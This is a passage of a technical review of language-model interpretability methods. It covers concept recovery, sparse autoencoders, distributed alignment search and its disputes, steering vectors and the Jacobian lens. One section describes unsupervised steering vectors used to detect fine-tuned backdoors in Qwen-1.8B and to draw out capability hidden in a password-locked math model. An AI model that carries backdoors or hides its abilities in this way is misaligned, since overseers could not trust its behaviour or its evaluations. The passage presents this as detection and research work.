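The full method scored highest in every case, although its advantage was small for three concepts with dense nonlinear mixing. In that case the difference was clearer on a second measure, disentanglement, which is high when each learned coordinate predicts only one true concept. The full method scored 0.89 on this measure, and the better baseline scored 0.54.

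Goyal and colleagues used 20,000 real biographies but simulated the answers to the income question. They assigned the behaviour groups from each person's recorded gender and occupation, so DistilBERT, Qwen and Llama supplied only the activations. The experiment shows that τ can recover gender and occupation from the activations when those concepts determine the group labels, but it provides no evidence that any of the three models uses them to judge income.

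The recovery also used some supervision. The size of τ was chosen by its disentanglement score on validation data, which requires knowing the true concepts. τ couldn't be chosen this way for a real behaviour whose concepts are unknown.

### The comparison with sparse autoencoders

Goyal and colleagues also tested published SAEs for every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The full set of latents retained almost all the information about gender and occupation, with an average informativeness of 0.95 for the dictionaries of 32,000 latents. But the two latents that best predicted the behaviour group did much worse. Even at the best layer, they scored 0.49 for disentanglement and 0.56 for informativeness, compared with 0.86 and 0.98 for the new method.

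Using the true labels to choose the best latent for each concept raised the highest disentanglement to 0.76, but informativeness in that case was only 0.62. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the SAEs had split the concepts into narrower latents, whereas τ can combine evidence about many occupations.

The paper acknowledges that the comparison is limited because SAEs do not learn to predict the behaviour. A fairer test would train τ on the SAE latents with the same two losses. The current comparison mainly shows that a concept defined by a particular behaviour rarely corresponds to a single SAE latent.

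### Refusal in Llama-3.1-8B

For the case study of Llama's own behaviour, Goyal and colleagues collected 500 harmful prompts, 500 harmless ones and 500 "pseudo-harmful" ones, which resemble harmful requests but are acceptable. They estimated Llama's probability of refusal from common phrases such as "I am sorry" and "I cannot", and sorted the prompts into groups with high, medium and low probability. They then trained τ to produce two coordinates.

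The three kinds of prompt formed separate clusters, although τ was not trained with those categories. With the prediction loss but no contrastive loss, the clusters differed along both coordinates at once. The full method aligned them with the axes, which Goyal and colleagues interpret as harmfulness and topic.

The alignment is weak evidence for two separate concepts, because the contrastive loss trains the groups to differ along single axes. What the axes represent is also uncertain. The three kinds of prompt came from different datasets, so the second axis could reflect writing style as well as topic. The first axis could reflect refusal itself. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports causal evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, including cases where a model refuses an instruction it internally represents as harmless.

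Goyal and colleagues say it is hard to verify the sparsity assumption in a given dataset or model. They take the refusal result as a sign that the assumption suits real data, but training would encourage axis-aligned clusters even if refusal depended on several concepts that always changed together.

### No interventions on the language model

Goyal and colleagues define interchange interventions only on M, the simplified model of behaviour. They report no swap, ablation or steering experiment on any of the language models, and leave steering for future work. The method therefore finds concepts that could explain the behaviour, but does not test whether changing them inside the network would change that behaviour.

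Even if both theorems held, they would identify a concept's value in each text but not the part of the activation that the model uses. If Llama stored gender in two places and used only one, τ could read the unused copy, like the concept vector that read E in the HI-Concept example. Editing that copy would not change the answer.

Steering would also require converting a changed concept value back into an activation, but the bottleneck has no decoder. For the language models, τ had between 2 and 16 layers, so its coordinates need not correspond to directions in activation space. One possible test is to search for a small edit to h that changes the first coordinate of ẑ but not the second, then run the model on the edited activation. Many edits could have that effect, so random edits of the same size and edits that change the second coordinate would be useful controls.

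Observing behaviour does not identify a unique steering vector either. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, point out that adding a direction that has no effect on later layers leaves a steering vector's effect unchanged. They added random perpendicular directions to steering vectors in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, which changed the target trait by less than 0.2 standard deviations on average. But two sentiment vectors pointing in largely opposite directions also had similar measured effects, which suggests that the steering may have been too weak to distinguish them.

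### Steering vectors from pairs of texts

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) presents a related method that does produce directions. It trains sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs) on the difference between two texts' activations. SSAEs need no behaviour groups or concept labels, and the researcher does not have to know which concepts changed within each pair.

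If the model represents concepts linearly, the difference between the activations h and h̃ is

h̃ − h = Σ_k Δ_k a_k

where Δ_k is the change in concept k and a_k is its direction. Concepts that stay the same disappear from the sum. An SSAE encodes the difference as a short list of estimated changes and rebuilds it with a linear decoder. Training minimises the squared rebuilding error while limiting the average sum of the absolute changes. Each decoder column is then a candidate steering vector.

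Suppose some pairs of biographies differ only in gender and others only in occupation. The SSAE needs one nonzero number for each pair if it uses the correct directions, but two if it uses their sum and difference. Sparsity therefore favours the correct directions.

The main theorem guarantees that the varying concepts can be recovered up to order and scale if their directions are linearly independent and the changes are diverse enough. For each concept, the pairs in which it stays fixed must together include changes in every other concept. With gender, occupation and language, pairs that always change two of the three are enough. With only gender and occupation, some pairs must change only gender and others only occupation. The theorem also assumes that the changes vary continuously, which is not true of a gender concept with two values, but Joshi and colleagues note that a weaker condition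 is sufficient.

The table gives MCC scores for Gemma-2-2B. The SAE is a published one trained on a large body of text, and the linear probe used the concept labels.

| Data | SSAE | Published SAE | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in different languages | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Words with two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Truthfulness questions | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
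| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The SSAE had a large advantage for words with correlated concepts, the case it was designed for, but almost none for refusal. MCC can also be misleading when the true concepts are correlated. If two concepts have a correlation of 0.8, their sum has a correlation of about 0.95 with each. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) gives an example with three concepts in which two remain mixed, yet the MCC rises from 0.80 towards 1 as their correlation increases.

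Joshi and colleagues mostly measured steering by whether a steered activation pointed in the same direction as the activation of the target text. In one test of the model's output, they added a gender direction at Gemma's last layer and counted pronouns in the continuations. The SSAE's direction needed less strength than the SAE's to produce mostly female pronouns. This test intervenes on the language model, but adding the direction at the last layer may only make words such as "she" more likely, without changing any earlier computation about gender.

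When Joshi and colleagues gave the SSAE more dimensions than there were varying concepts, concept recovery (measured by MCC) fell substantially but steering accuracy rose.

### Separate concepts with overlapping effects

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether well-separated concepts can be changed independently. They generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, then trained SAEs and SSAEs on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Most latents predicted only one concept, but each concept was usually spread over several latents.

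They then steered the latent most correlated with each concept value and used probes at the final layer to measure the changes in all the concepts. Their selectivity score is the change in the intended value divided by the sum of the changes in values of other concepts. SSAEs averaged between 0.29 and 0.50, so the unintended changes together exceeded the intended one. The sum includes up to nine other values, so at a selectivity of 0.50 each unintended change would typically be about a quarter as large as the intended one. Some latents were much more selective, and the best scored 1.29.

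Steering two latents together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. The unintended changes therefore came from the individual latents, not from interactions between them. Each latent affected several concepts, despite appearing to represent only one. These results are a good reason to doubt that Goyal and colleagues' high disentanglement scores would translate into selective control of Llama.

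### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that researchers should state exactly which causal quantity they want to measure and whether their evidence can determine it. Their position paper distinguishes three kinds of question, with refusal as the example:

1. **Association:** do certain activations predict refusal?
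2. **Intervention:** does changing those activations change the rate of refusal?
3. **Counterfactual:** for a particular prompt that the model answered, would a given change have made it refuse?

Goyal and colleagues define their concepts with counterfactual swaps, but their experiments on language models show only associations. The theorems could partly make up for this if their assumptions held, because M would then describe how the behaviour depends on the concepts. Even then, the theorems would not show what a particular edit to Llama's activations does. Goyal's (2026) thesis proposal, *Disentangling Internal Factors and Mechanisms for Interpreting and Steering Language Model Behavior*, makes a related criticism that evaluations of current methods do not test whether a representation is specific to its intended property and stable across contexts.

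A researcher can test a counterfactual claim about a specified edit to a network with fixed weights by running the same prompt with and without the edit. The position paper is therefore too pessimistic about such edits when it treats counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. A claim about a concept, such as what the model would have answered had the person been a woman, is harder to verify because someone must first decide which activations represent gender and what should stay fixed.

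Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence supports. The estimate is rough because it depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates". They caution that the gaps between claims and evidence reflect unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings.

The main alternative they discuss is to judge methods by their success on practical tasks, without requiring a uniquely correct set of concepts. They reply that success on one task gives little reason to expect success on another unless it rules out explanations that would fail on the second task. Identifiability theorems can help by specifying what the data must contain, such as biographies in which gender changes but occupation stays the same. But when nobody can check a theorem's assumptions, as with sparsity in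 the refusal study, interventions on new kinds of prompts would be more convincing evidence than the theorem.

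## Searching for a subspace by swapping activations

Goyal and colleagues defined their swaps only on a simplified model of the behaviour. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which makes the swaps inside the network and learns from the results. The researcher writes down how the network might solve a task, then searches for a subspace (the space spanned by one or more directions) that carries one of the intermediate values in that solution. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where".

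### A causal model and a rotation

A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, the inputs P and Q are each true or false, V₁ copies P, V₂ copies Q, and the output is true only if V₁ and V₂ are both true. The causal model is a causal abstraction of a network if every intervention on its variables has the same effect as the matching intervention on the network. An alignment determines which interventions match. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) defines an alignment as a division of the network's variables into one block for each variable of the causal model and one unused block, with a map from the values of each used block to the values of its variable.

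The network in the example has two hidden units and codes true as 1 and false as 0:

h₁ = 0.940x₁ − 0.342x₂

h₂ = 0.342x₁ + 0.940x₂

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

A positive output means "true", and the network is right on all four inputs. To test whether it carries V₁, take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Copying V₁ from the source makes both variables true, so the causal model's output changes from false to true. In the network, the swap goes as follows:

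1. The base activation is (−0.342, 0.940) and the source activation is (0.598, 1.282).
2. Copying only the first hidden unit gives (0.598, 0.940) and an output of −0.262, which is still "false". The first unit does not carry V₁.
3. Rotating both activations by −20° turns them into (0, 1) and (1, 1).
4. Copying the first rotated coordinate from the source turns the base into (1, 1).
5. Rotating back gives (0.598, 1.282) and an output of 0.079, which is "true", as the causal model predicts.

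Each hidden unit mixes the two inputs, but the direction (0.940, 0.342) carries the first input alone. In a large network nobody knows the rotation in advance, so DAS learns it. Let R be the rotation matrix, and let D be a matrix that keeps the first k rotated coordinates and sets the others to zero. The activation after the swap is

h̃ = h + RᵀDR(s − h)

where h comes from the base and s from the source. If y* is the causal model's output after the same swap, training minimises

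−Σ log ψ(h̃)_y*

over many pairs of inputs. It changes R but not the network or the causal model. With k = 1, this is the earlier interchange formula with a learned direction. When the causal model has several variables, each gets its own rotated coordinates, and Grant and colleagues point out that the leftover coordinates hold activity that has no role in the causal model.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the same output as the causal model. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, so that (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are both "true". Their causal model first computes whether the objects in each pair are equal. With 16 units per layer and eight rotated coordinates, DAS reached an IIA of 100% at the first layer. The best alignment with groups of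 neurons reached 60% in a direct search, and 73% when Geiger and colleagues chose the neurons closest to the learned subspace. All these scores are the best of three runs, measured on the training data.

### Testing for a particular value

Ablation can show that removing something changes the output, but an edit that merely damages the model may change it too. A swap has to produce a specific answer, which is sometimes the original one. If the first pair of objects is equal in both the base and the source, copying "equal" from the source to the base should not change the answer, even when the two inputs contain completely different objects. A subspace that carried the objects themselves would often fail this test. When there are only two possible answers, random damage can produce the right one about half the time, so an IIA of 50% may not be evidence that the subspace carries the concept.

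Even when a subspace gets a perfect score, it can be unclear what the subspace contains. Geiger and colleagues also studied a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. DAS found a subspace that behaved like the relation between the two words, such as "taxi" implying "car", with an IIA of 100%. They then searched inside that subspace and found parts that carried the identity of each word, with an IIA of up to 98%. So the subspace held the two words, and later layers could work out the relation from them. The same check on the equality network scored only about 50%, which suggests that this network stores the relation itself.

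### Boundless DAS and price comparisons

In DAS, someone has to choose the number of swapped coordinates, k. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, removed this choice by learning where each variable's block of coordinates begins and ends. In their version, Boundless DAS, rotated coordinate j becomes a mixture of the two inputs:

(1 − Mⱼ) × base value + Mⱼ × source value

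Mⱼ = σ((j − start)/β) × σ((end − j)/β)

If a block runs from 0 to 100 and β is 1, coordinate 98 takes 88% of its value from the source and coordinate 102 takes 12%. Training gradually lowers β, which sharpens the boundary, and the final test uses only complete swaps.

Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters that its developers had trained to follow instructions. The prompt told Alpaca to say yes only if an item cost between two stated amounts, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and then gave a price. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. The researchers compared four causal models, each of which would solve the task perfectly:

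| Intermediate variables | Highest IIA | Approximate IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Is the price above the lower limit? | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Is it above the lower limit? Is it below the upper limit? | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the two limits | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| The pair of limits | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The highest IIA in each row is the maximum over all the layers and token positions that Wu and colleagues searched, which raises every row's score. The first two causal models still did much better than the others, and their scores stayed high on new prompts. Wu and colleagues trained a rotation for the first causal model with limits of $5.49 and $8.49, then tested it with limits of $2.51 and $5.51. The highest IIA was 0.94 in training and 0.95 in the test. For the second causal model, it was 0.83 both when they added irrelevant text to the prompt and when they changed the answers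 from "yes" and "no" to "True" and "False". With the changed answers, the alignment weakened in the last few layers, where the activations presumably depend more on the particular answer word.

Boundless DAS reached an IIA of up to 69% on a randomly initialised control model of the same size, barely above the 66% from always giving the most common answer. It also found subspaces that made this model output "dog" or "give". But this model's IIA fell to zero on the tests with new prompts, so those tests are much better evidence about Alpaca than the original scores.

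The experiment supports the claim that Alpaca checks the price against the limits. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a failed search doesn't prove that a variable is absent, so the low scores for the other two causal models are weaker evidence that Alpaca doesn't use them. The search can also test only causal models that somebody has thought of.

### An effect that the whole layer doesn't have

Training a subspace to change the output can also produce a misleading result. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, point out that a swap along a direction works only if the two inputs' activations differ along that direction and moving along it can change the output. A learned direction can get the first property from one component and the second from an unrelated one.

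Suppose a layer's activation is (1, 0) when a concept is present and (−1, 0) when it is absent, and the layer's effect on the prediction is p = σ(2h₂). The first coordinate varies with the concept, but later layers ignore it. The second is dormant: it could change the prediction, but it is zero on every real input. Take a base without the concept and a source with it:

- Swapping the whole activation gives (1, 0), and p stays at 0.5.
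- Swapping either coordinate alone also leaves p at 0.5.
- Swapping along r = (0.707, 0.707) adds r(r·s − r·h) = (1, 1) to the base. The result is (0, 1), and p rises to 0.881.

The reverse swap gives (0, −1) and lowers p to 0.119. The direction therefore appears to control the concept both ways, although the model uses none of the layer's information about the concept. DAS would tend to find this direction. A swap along a direction at angle θ to the first axis sets h₂ to sin 2θ, which is largest at 45°, so training on the output favors an equal mixture of the two components.

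Makelov and colleagues found such a case in GPT-2 small on the name-completion task. The model uses the order of the two names to avoid repeating the wrong one. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 send this information to heads in later layers, and that the feed-forward block in layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues trained DAS directions in the hidden layer of that block and in the residual stream just after it. The first number in the table is the average percentage by which the swap reduces the right name's lead over the wrong name, measured in logits. Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average, which is the aim of the swap.

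| Swapped part | Reduction in lead | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward hidden layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without the part that the block's output ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without the part that the main name-copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

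In the feed-forward block, swapping activations along the learned direction removed nearly half of the lead, while swapping the whole layer slightly increased it. Removing the ignored component from the direction eliminated most of its effect. Removing the corresponding component from the residual stream direction made little difference, and Makelov and colleagues accept that direction as a faithful account of how the model represents name order.

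Feed-forward blocks are especially prone to this problem. In GPT-2 small, each block's output matrix reduces 3,072 hidden values to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the block's output. Some of these dimensions are likely to vary with almost any concept. Makelov and colleagues replaced a block's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect.

### The reply and what remains in dispute

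Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They first object that the test can reject good directions. In Makelov and colleagues' example of a three-unit network, the activation for an input x is (x, 0, x) and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The third unit carries x to the output, so the direction (0, 0, 1) should pass the test. Removing the part of this direction that doesn't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Using that vector to swap the activation for x = 5 into the run on x = 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, a loss of 80% of the effect.

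This calculation differs from the original test, in which Makelov and colleagues rescale the remaining vector to length one. A footnote in the reply says rescaling would make the loss larger, but it removes the loss, because a swap along (0, 0.894, 0.447) gives exactly 5. The misleading direction in this network, (0.707, 0.707, 0), leaves the same vector after rescaling, so the test can't distinguish the two directions when there is only one output. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the block has 768 outputs. The reply's broader point still holds, since real activations vary partly along directions that later weights ignore, and a good direction may include some of that variation.

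The second objection is that the direction in the feed-forward block changed only 4.2% of answers, in a model that gets over 90% right. Wu and colleagues regard this as a failure to find anything, and a researcher who relied on IIA would have discarded that direction. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components usually contribute to a signal, so one that consistently removes half of the lead is important, and three such components together would change the answer.

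They also reported misleading directions for factual recall, such as ones that made GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The reply's criticism is stronger here because they trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction only had to reproduce one known answer.

The two sides agree that name order is found in the residual stream at layer 8, where the reply reports an IIA of about 70%. Geiger is an author of both the reply and the 2024 conference version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. The two sides still disagree about how to interpret a subspace that has an effect when swapping the whole layer has none. In the two-dimensional example, swapping along (0.707, 0.707) changes the logit by +2 and swapping along (0.707, −0.707) changes it by −2. One could say that the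 layer represents the concept twice and the two effects cancel. Makelov and colleagues think it implausible that so many feed-forward blocks would contain pairs that cancel like this, while Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported case as "latent causal structure". Both readings support the claim that an edit can control the output, but the lack of any effect from swapping the whole layer is strong evidence against the claim that the model uses this layer to carry the concept.

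### Comparing the part with the whole

Any subspace can be checked by comparing the effect of swapping it with the effect of swapping the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that when an activation is divided into perpendicular parts, the first-order effects of swapping the parts add up to the effect of swapping the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts together push the output in the opposite direction. DAS's usual loss rewards larger effects, so it tends to select such parts.

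Researchers trained single DAS directions at 18,221 combinations of layer and position in six small language models. At 16,489 of these sites, swapping only the learned direction changed the output significantly more than swapping the whole activation. At 4,300 sites, swapping the learned direction had an effect even though swapping the whole activation did not significantly shift the output in the intended way. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the entire input. About half of the excess over the whole-activation swap came from changes in attention, because a learned direction can make later positions attend more to the edited one.

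Changing the training objective removed most of the excess. At the last activation before the output, swapping the whole activation has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. Directions trained with the usual loss typically had 1.6 to 3 times that effect, while directions trained to match it were typically within 3%. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore recommend reporting the effect of each learned direction beside that of the whole activation, and repeating the swap with attention held fixed.

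The AND network shows how the choice of training pairs can also help. For base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), tilting the correct direction by 12.5° raises the output from 0.079 to 0.146, so training on this pair favors the tilt. For base (1, 1) and source (1, 0), copying V₁ should leave the answer unchanged, but the tilted direction wrongly changes it to "false". Tanyel and Ayvaz always used the source's own answer as the target, so they had no pairs of this second kind. Including such pairs should reduce the excess, though it may not eliminate it.

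Comparing the effect of swapping a direction with the effect of swapping the whole activation can't prove that the direction is right or wrong. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accept had a larger effect than the whole activation, 140.7% against 123.6%, while the misleading direction in the three-unit network has exactly the same effect as the whole. When a test requires other attributes to stay unchanged, as in the benchmark RAVEL, swapping the whole activation should fail even if swapping only part of it succeeds.

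### Maps that can match any algorithm

DAS uses a rotation, so it can find only variables that occupy a linear subspace. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this, and any invertible map of the activations would satisfy it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without the restriction almost any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of almost any network that solves it. Their theorem covers swaps whose values come from real inputs, and it has five assumptions:

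1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

The argument relies mainly on the second and third assumptions. If every text has its own activation, a flexible enough map can identify the text from its activation and assign it the value that the algorithm's variable takes for that text. A swap then produces a new combination of values, and the map can send that combination to an activation for which the network gives the required output. The algorithm's structure therefore comes from the map, and the network only needs to have a distinct activation for each text and be able to produce the required outputs.

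Sutter and colleagues also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They repeated the equality experiment with invertible neural networks in place of rotations. With rotations, IIA fell sharply at the third layer, but with the non-linear maps it was nearly perfect at every layer. The variables' apparent location therefore depended on the type of map. Non-linear maps also reached over 80% IIA on a randomly initialised network.

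On the name-completion task, they used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Non-linear maps gave near-perfect IIA for randomly initialised models of every size, though none of these models could do the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map matched it to the algorithm throughout training. Rotations came close to a perfect match only when the model was fully trained. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes a network that solves the task. They came from held-out examples, so memorising the training pairs can't explain them.

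Sutter and colleagues describe a dilemma. Searching only linear subspaces may miss variables that the model encodes in other ways, but removing that restriction can make success meaningless. The theory of causal abstraction can't resolve this, because an abstraction still holds after one rewrites the model's variables with an invertible map, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* explains. Any preference for one set of coordinates has to rest on evidence about how networks encode concepts.

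Some evidence supports the choice of a linear subspace. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do. The circles for days and months are consistent with this, because a circle lies in a two-dimensional linear subspace that DAS could find. But most searches have looked only for linear subspaces, so the lack of known exceptions is weaker evidence than it seems.

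A linear map doesn't completely remove the problem. Geiger and colleagues found that even rotations could raise IIA on a random network if its hidden layer was far wider than its input, because a larger space contains more accidental structure for the search to find. Running the same search on a randomly initialised copy of the model is therefore a sensible control for either kind of map. Another is testing the learned map on new kinds of prompt, which exposed the accidental alignments in the random copy of Alpaca's architecture.

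## Searching without labels for directions that change later computation

Distributed alignment search can only test causal models that somebody has already thought of. Another approach is to look for directions in which a small change to the activations greatly changes the model's later computation, and then work out what those directions mean. This can turn up behaviour that nobody would have thought to test for. However, a direction can have a large effect without corresponding to any concept.

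### Unsupervised steering vectors

Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, search for steering vectors without labelled examples. They add a vector θ to the residual stream at an early layer and adjust it to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. For a single prompt, the objective is

maximise Σₜ ‖h′ₜ(θ) − h′ₜ(0)‖ᵖ, with ‖θ‖ = R

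Here h′ₜ(θ) is the later layer's activation at token position t after adding θ, and R is the size of the push. A larger p favours big changes at a few tokens over small changes at many. The search goes as follows:

1. Start with a random θ of length R.
2. Run the prompt with and without θ, and use the gradient to increase the difference between the two runs while keeping the length at R.
3. Repeat from other random starting points. To get more varied results, one can require each new vector to be perpendicular to the earlier ones.
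4. Let the model write text with each vector added, and read the results.

The size of the push affects which directions the search can find. Suppose a push of a along one direction changes the later activation's first coordinate by 2a. A push of b along a perpendicular direction changes the second coordinate by 10(b − 1) if b is greater than 1, and otherwise does nothing. With a push of size R = 1, the search finds the first direction, which produces a change of 2. With R = 2, the first direction produces a change of 4 and the second a change of 10. The search can then end at either one, depending on where it starts. Attribution would miss the second direction because the slope along it is zero at the unedited activation.

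For most of their examples, Mack and Turner found an intermediate vector length at which the model's text was fluent and clearly different from its usual answer. They had expected that shorter vectors might do nothing and longer ones might produce gibberish. When random vectors of the same length changed the text at all, the result was mostly a rephrasing of the usual answer. This comparison is based on Mack's impressions of the text, not on a measurement.

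### Recovering hidden behaviour

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its prompt contains a trigger. Mack and Turner detected backdoors that fine-tuning had put into two versions of Qwen-1.8B, a small language model, on an arithmetic task. They trained the vectors on a single prompt without the trigger. The method failed to detect some subtler backdoors.

A vector trained on one arithmetic prompt made the base version of Qwen-1.8B write out its reasoning. The model's accuracy on other problems of the same kind rose from 11% to 63%. The training objective contained no correct answers, so the vector can't have taught the model arithmetic. This is good evidence that the model already had the ability and that the vector made the model more likely to use it.

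Mack later reported a similar result for a "password-locked" version of the math model DeepSeek-Math-7B, which performs well only when the prompt contains a password. A vector from a newer, more efficient training algorithm raised the model's score without the password from 3% to 23% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

### Deep causal transcoding

Training vectors one after another is slow. Mack's follow-up, *Deep Causal Transcoding* (2024), instead fits a small network to the effects of many pushes across ten or more layers. In simplified form, the network is

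h′(θ) − h′(0) ≈ Σⱼ s(vⱼ·θ)uⱼ

where s is a simple function, such as a linear or quadratic one. Each vⱼ is a direction in the early layer, and uⱼ is the change that a push along it causes in the later layer. The transcoders described earlier learn to predict a block's output on real text, whereas this network learns how the model responds to artificial pushes. Mack found that the input directions vⱼ worked as steering vectors and that ablating the output directions uⱼ changed the model's behaviour in predictable ways.

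If s is linear, the network approximates the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each later coordinate changes with each earlier one.

### Large effects without a clear meaning

A commenter on Mack and Turner's post raised the concern that a vector chosen to maximise the change in later activations may do so by producing activations that never occur on real text. In the example above, if b never exceeds 1 on real text, the second direction's large effect plays no part in the model's ordinary predictions. Finding such a direction is acceptable when looking for a backdoor, because the trigger may never occur in ordinary text, but it is a problem when the aim is to explain why the model called a film review negative.

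The change in later activations may also not affect the output, because the objective measures distances between activations. Like an SAE's reconstruction error, it gives more weight to a large coordinate that doesn't affect the prediction than to a small one that does. *Unsupervised Discovery of Steering Vectors* later used a loss based on the KL divergence between outputs instead. It trained 20 small weight changes on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, but only five corresponded to a steering vector with a clear interpretation.

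Requiring the vectors to be perpendicular doesn't ensure that they represent different concepts. *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* (2024) started from one vector found by Mack and Turner's method and produced more than 800 perpendicular vectors with similar effects. If the later layers responded linearly, the average of 800 such vectors, rescaled to the same length, would have about 28 times (the square root of 800) the effect of each one. A search for the largest effect should have found that direction first, so the response is probably far from linear. Finding a vector that makes the model write code also doesn't show that the model itself represents coding along that direction.

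### The Jacobian lens

To label an unsupervised steering vector, someone has to read the text the model produces when steered with it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) avoids this step with a method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which computes one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary.

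Let hₜ be the activation at some layer and token position t, and let zₛ be the final activation at position s, which is either t or a later position. A small push δ to hₜ changes zₛ by approximately

(∂zₛ/∂hₜ)δ

The matrix ∂zₛ/∂hₜ is the Jacobian for this prompt and these two positions. The J-lens averages it:

J = average of ∂zₛ/∂hₜ over prompts, positions t and positions s ≥ t

The model's output matrix has a row u_w for each token w. Apart from a normalisation step, the logit of w is u_w·z. On average, the push therefore changes the logit of w by

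u_w·(Jδ) = v_w·δ, where v_w = Jᵀu_w

The vector v_w is the J-lens vector for token w at that layer. To read an activation h, one computes v_w·h for every token w and lists the highest-scoring tokens, again leaving out the normalisation. The logit lens does the same with u_w in place of v_w.

For example, suppose the later layers add twice the second coordinate to the first, and the logit of "spider" is the resulting first coordinate. Then the logit lens uses the direction u_w = (1, 0), while the J-lens uses v_w = (1, 2) because it takes the later layers into account. For an activation of (0, 3), the logit lens gives "spider" a score of 0 and the J-lens gives it a score of 6.

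Gurnee and colleagues averaged across 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each, though ten passages were enough to outperform the alternatives they tested. The computation needs no labels or training.

### Why the lens averages over contexts

The Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to mention a concept with its use of the concept in that prompt. Suppose that a push along the model's direction for spiders raises the logit of "spider" by 0.5 in every context, and also raises the logit of "8" by 3 in questions about legs. Judging from one such question, the direction would seem to mean "8". But if these questions make up 1% of contexts, the average effect is 0.5 for "spider" and only 0.03 for "8".

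*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, 2026) derives which features survive this averaging. The lens favours directions along which small changes grow as they pass through the layers, provided they grow in a consistent way. Varying a feature's consistency in a toy transformer changed the lens's response to it as the theory predicted. Unsupervised steering also favours directions that the later layers amplify, but it can succeed even if the effect occurs on only one prompt.

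Averaging cancels effects with opposite signs. In the earlier example with p = σ(2ZW), the average slope for Z is zero, so averaging hides Z, just as correlation did.

### Small pushes and regression

Another way to translate an early activation into tokens is to train a linear map to predict the model's final output from it. This method is called the tuned lens. Gurnee and colleagues compared all three lenses on prompts for which they knew an unspoken intermediate step. For "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun", the J-lens read "color" in the early middle layers, then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens read "red" from layer 38 onwards. (Gurnee and colleagues number layers from 0 to 100, as percentages of the model's depth.)

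The J-lens recovered the intermediates more reliably than the other two lenses on all six kinds of prompt. On two-step questions, ablating its direction for the intermediate also changed the output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as ablating the corresponding direction from either of the others. Yet the J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, and the tuned lens was the best.

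Nanda (2026), in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, explains how a regression differs from the Jacobian. A regression learns what the model usually goes on to compute when it processes "Mars", including "red". The Jacobian measures the effect of an infinitesimal change to the activation, which is too small to trigger that further computation, so it mostly reflects what is already in the activation.

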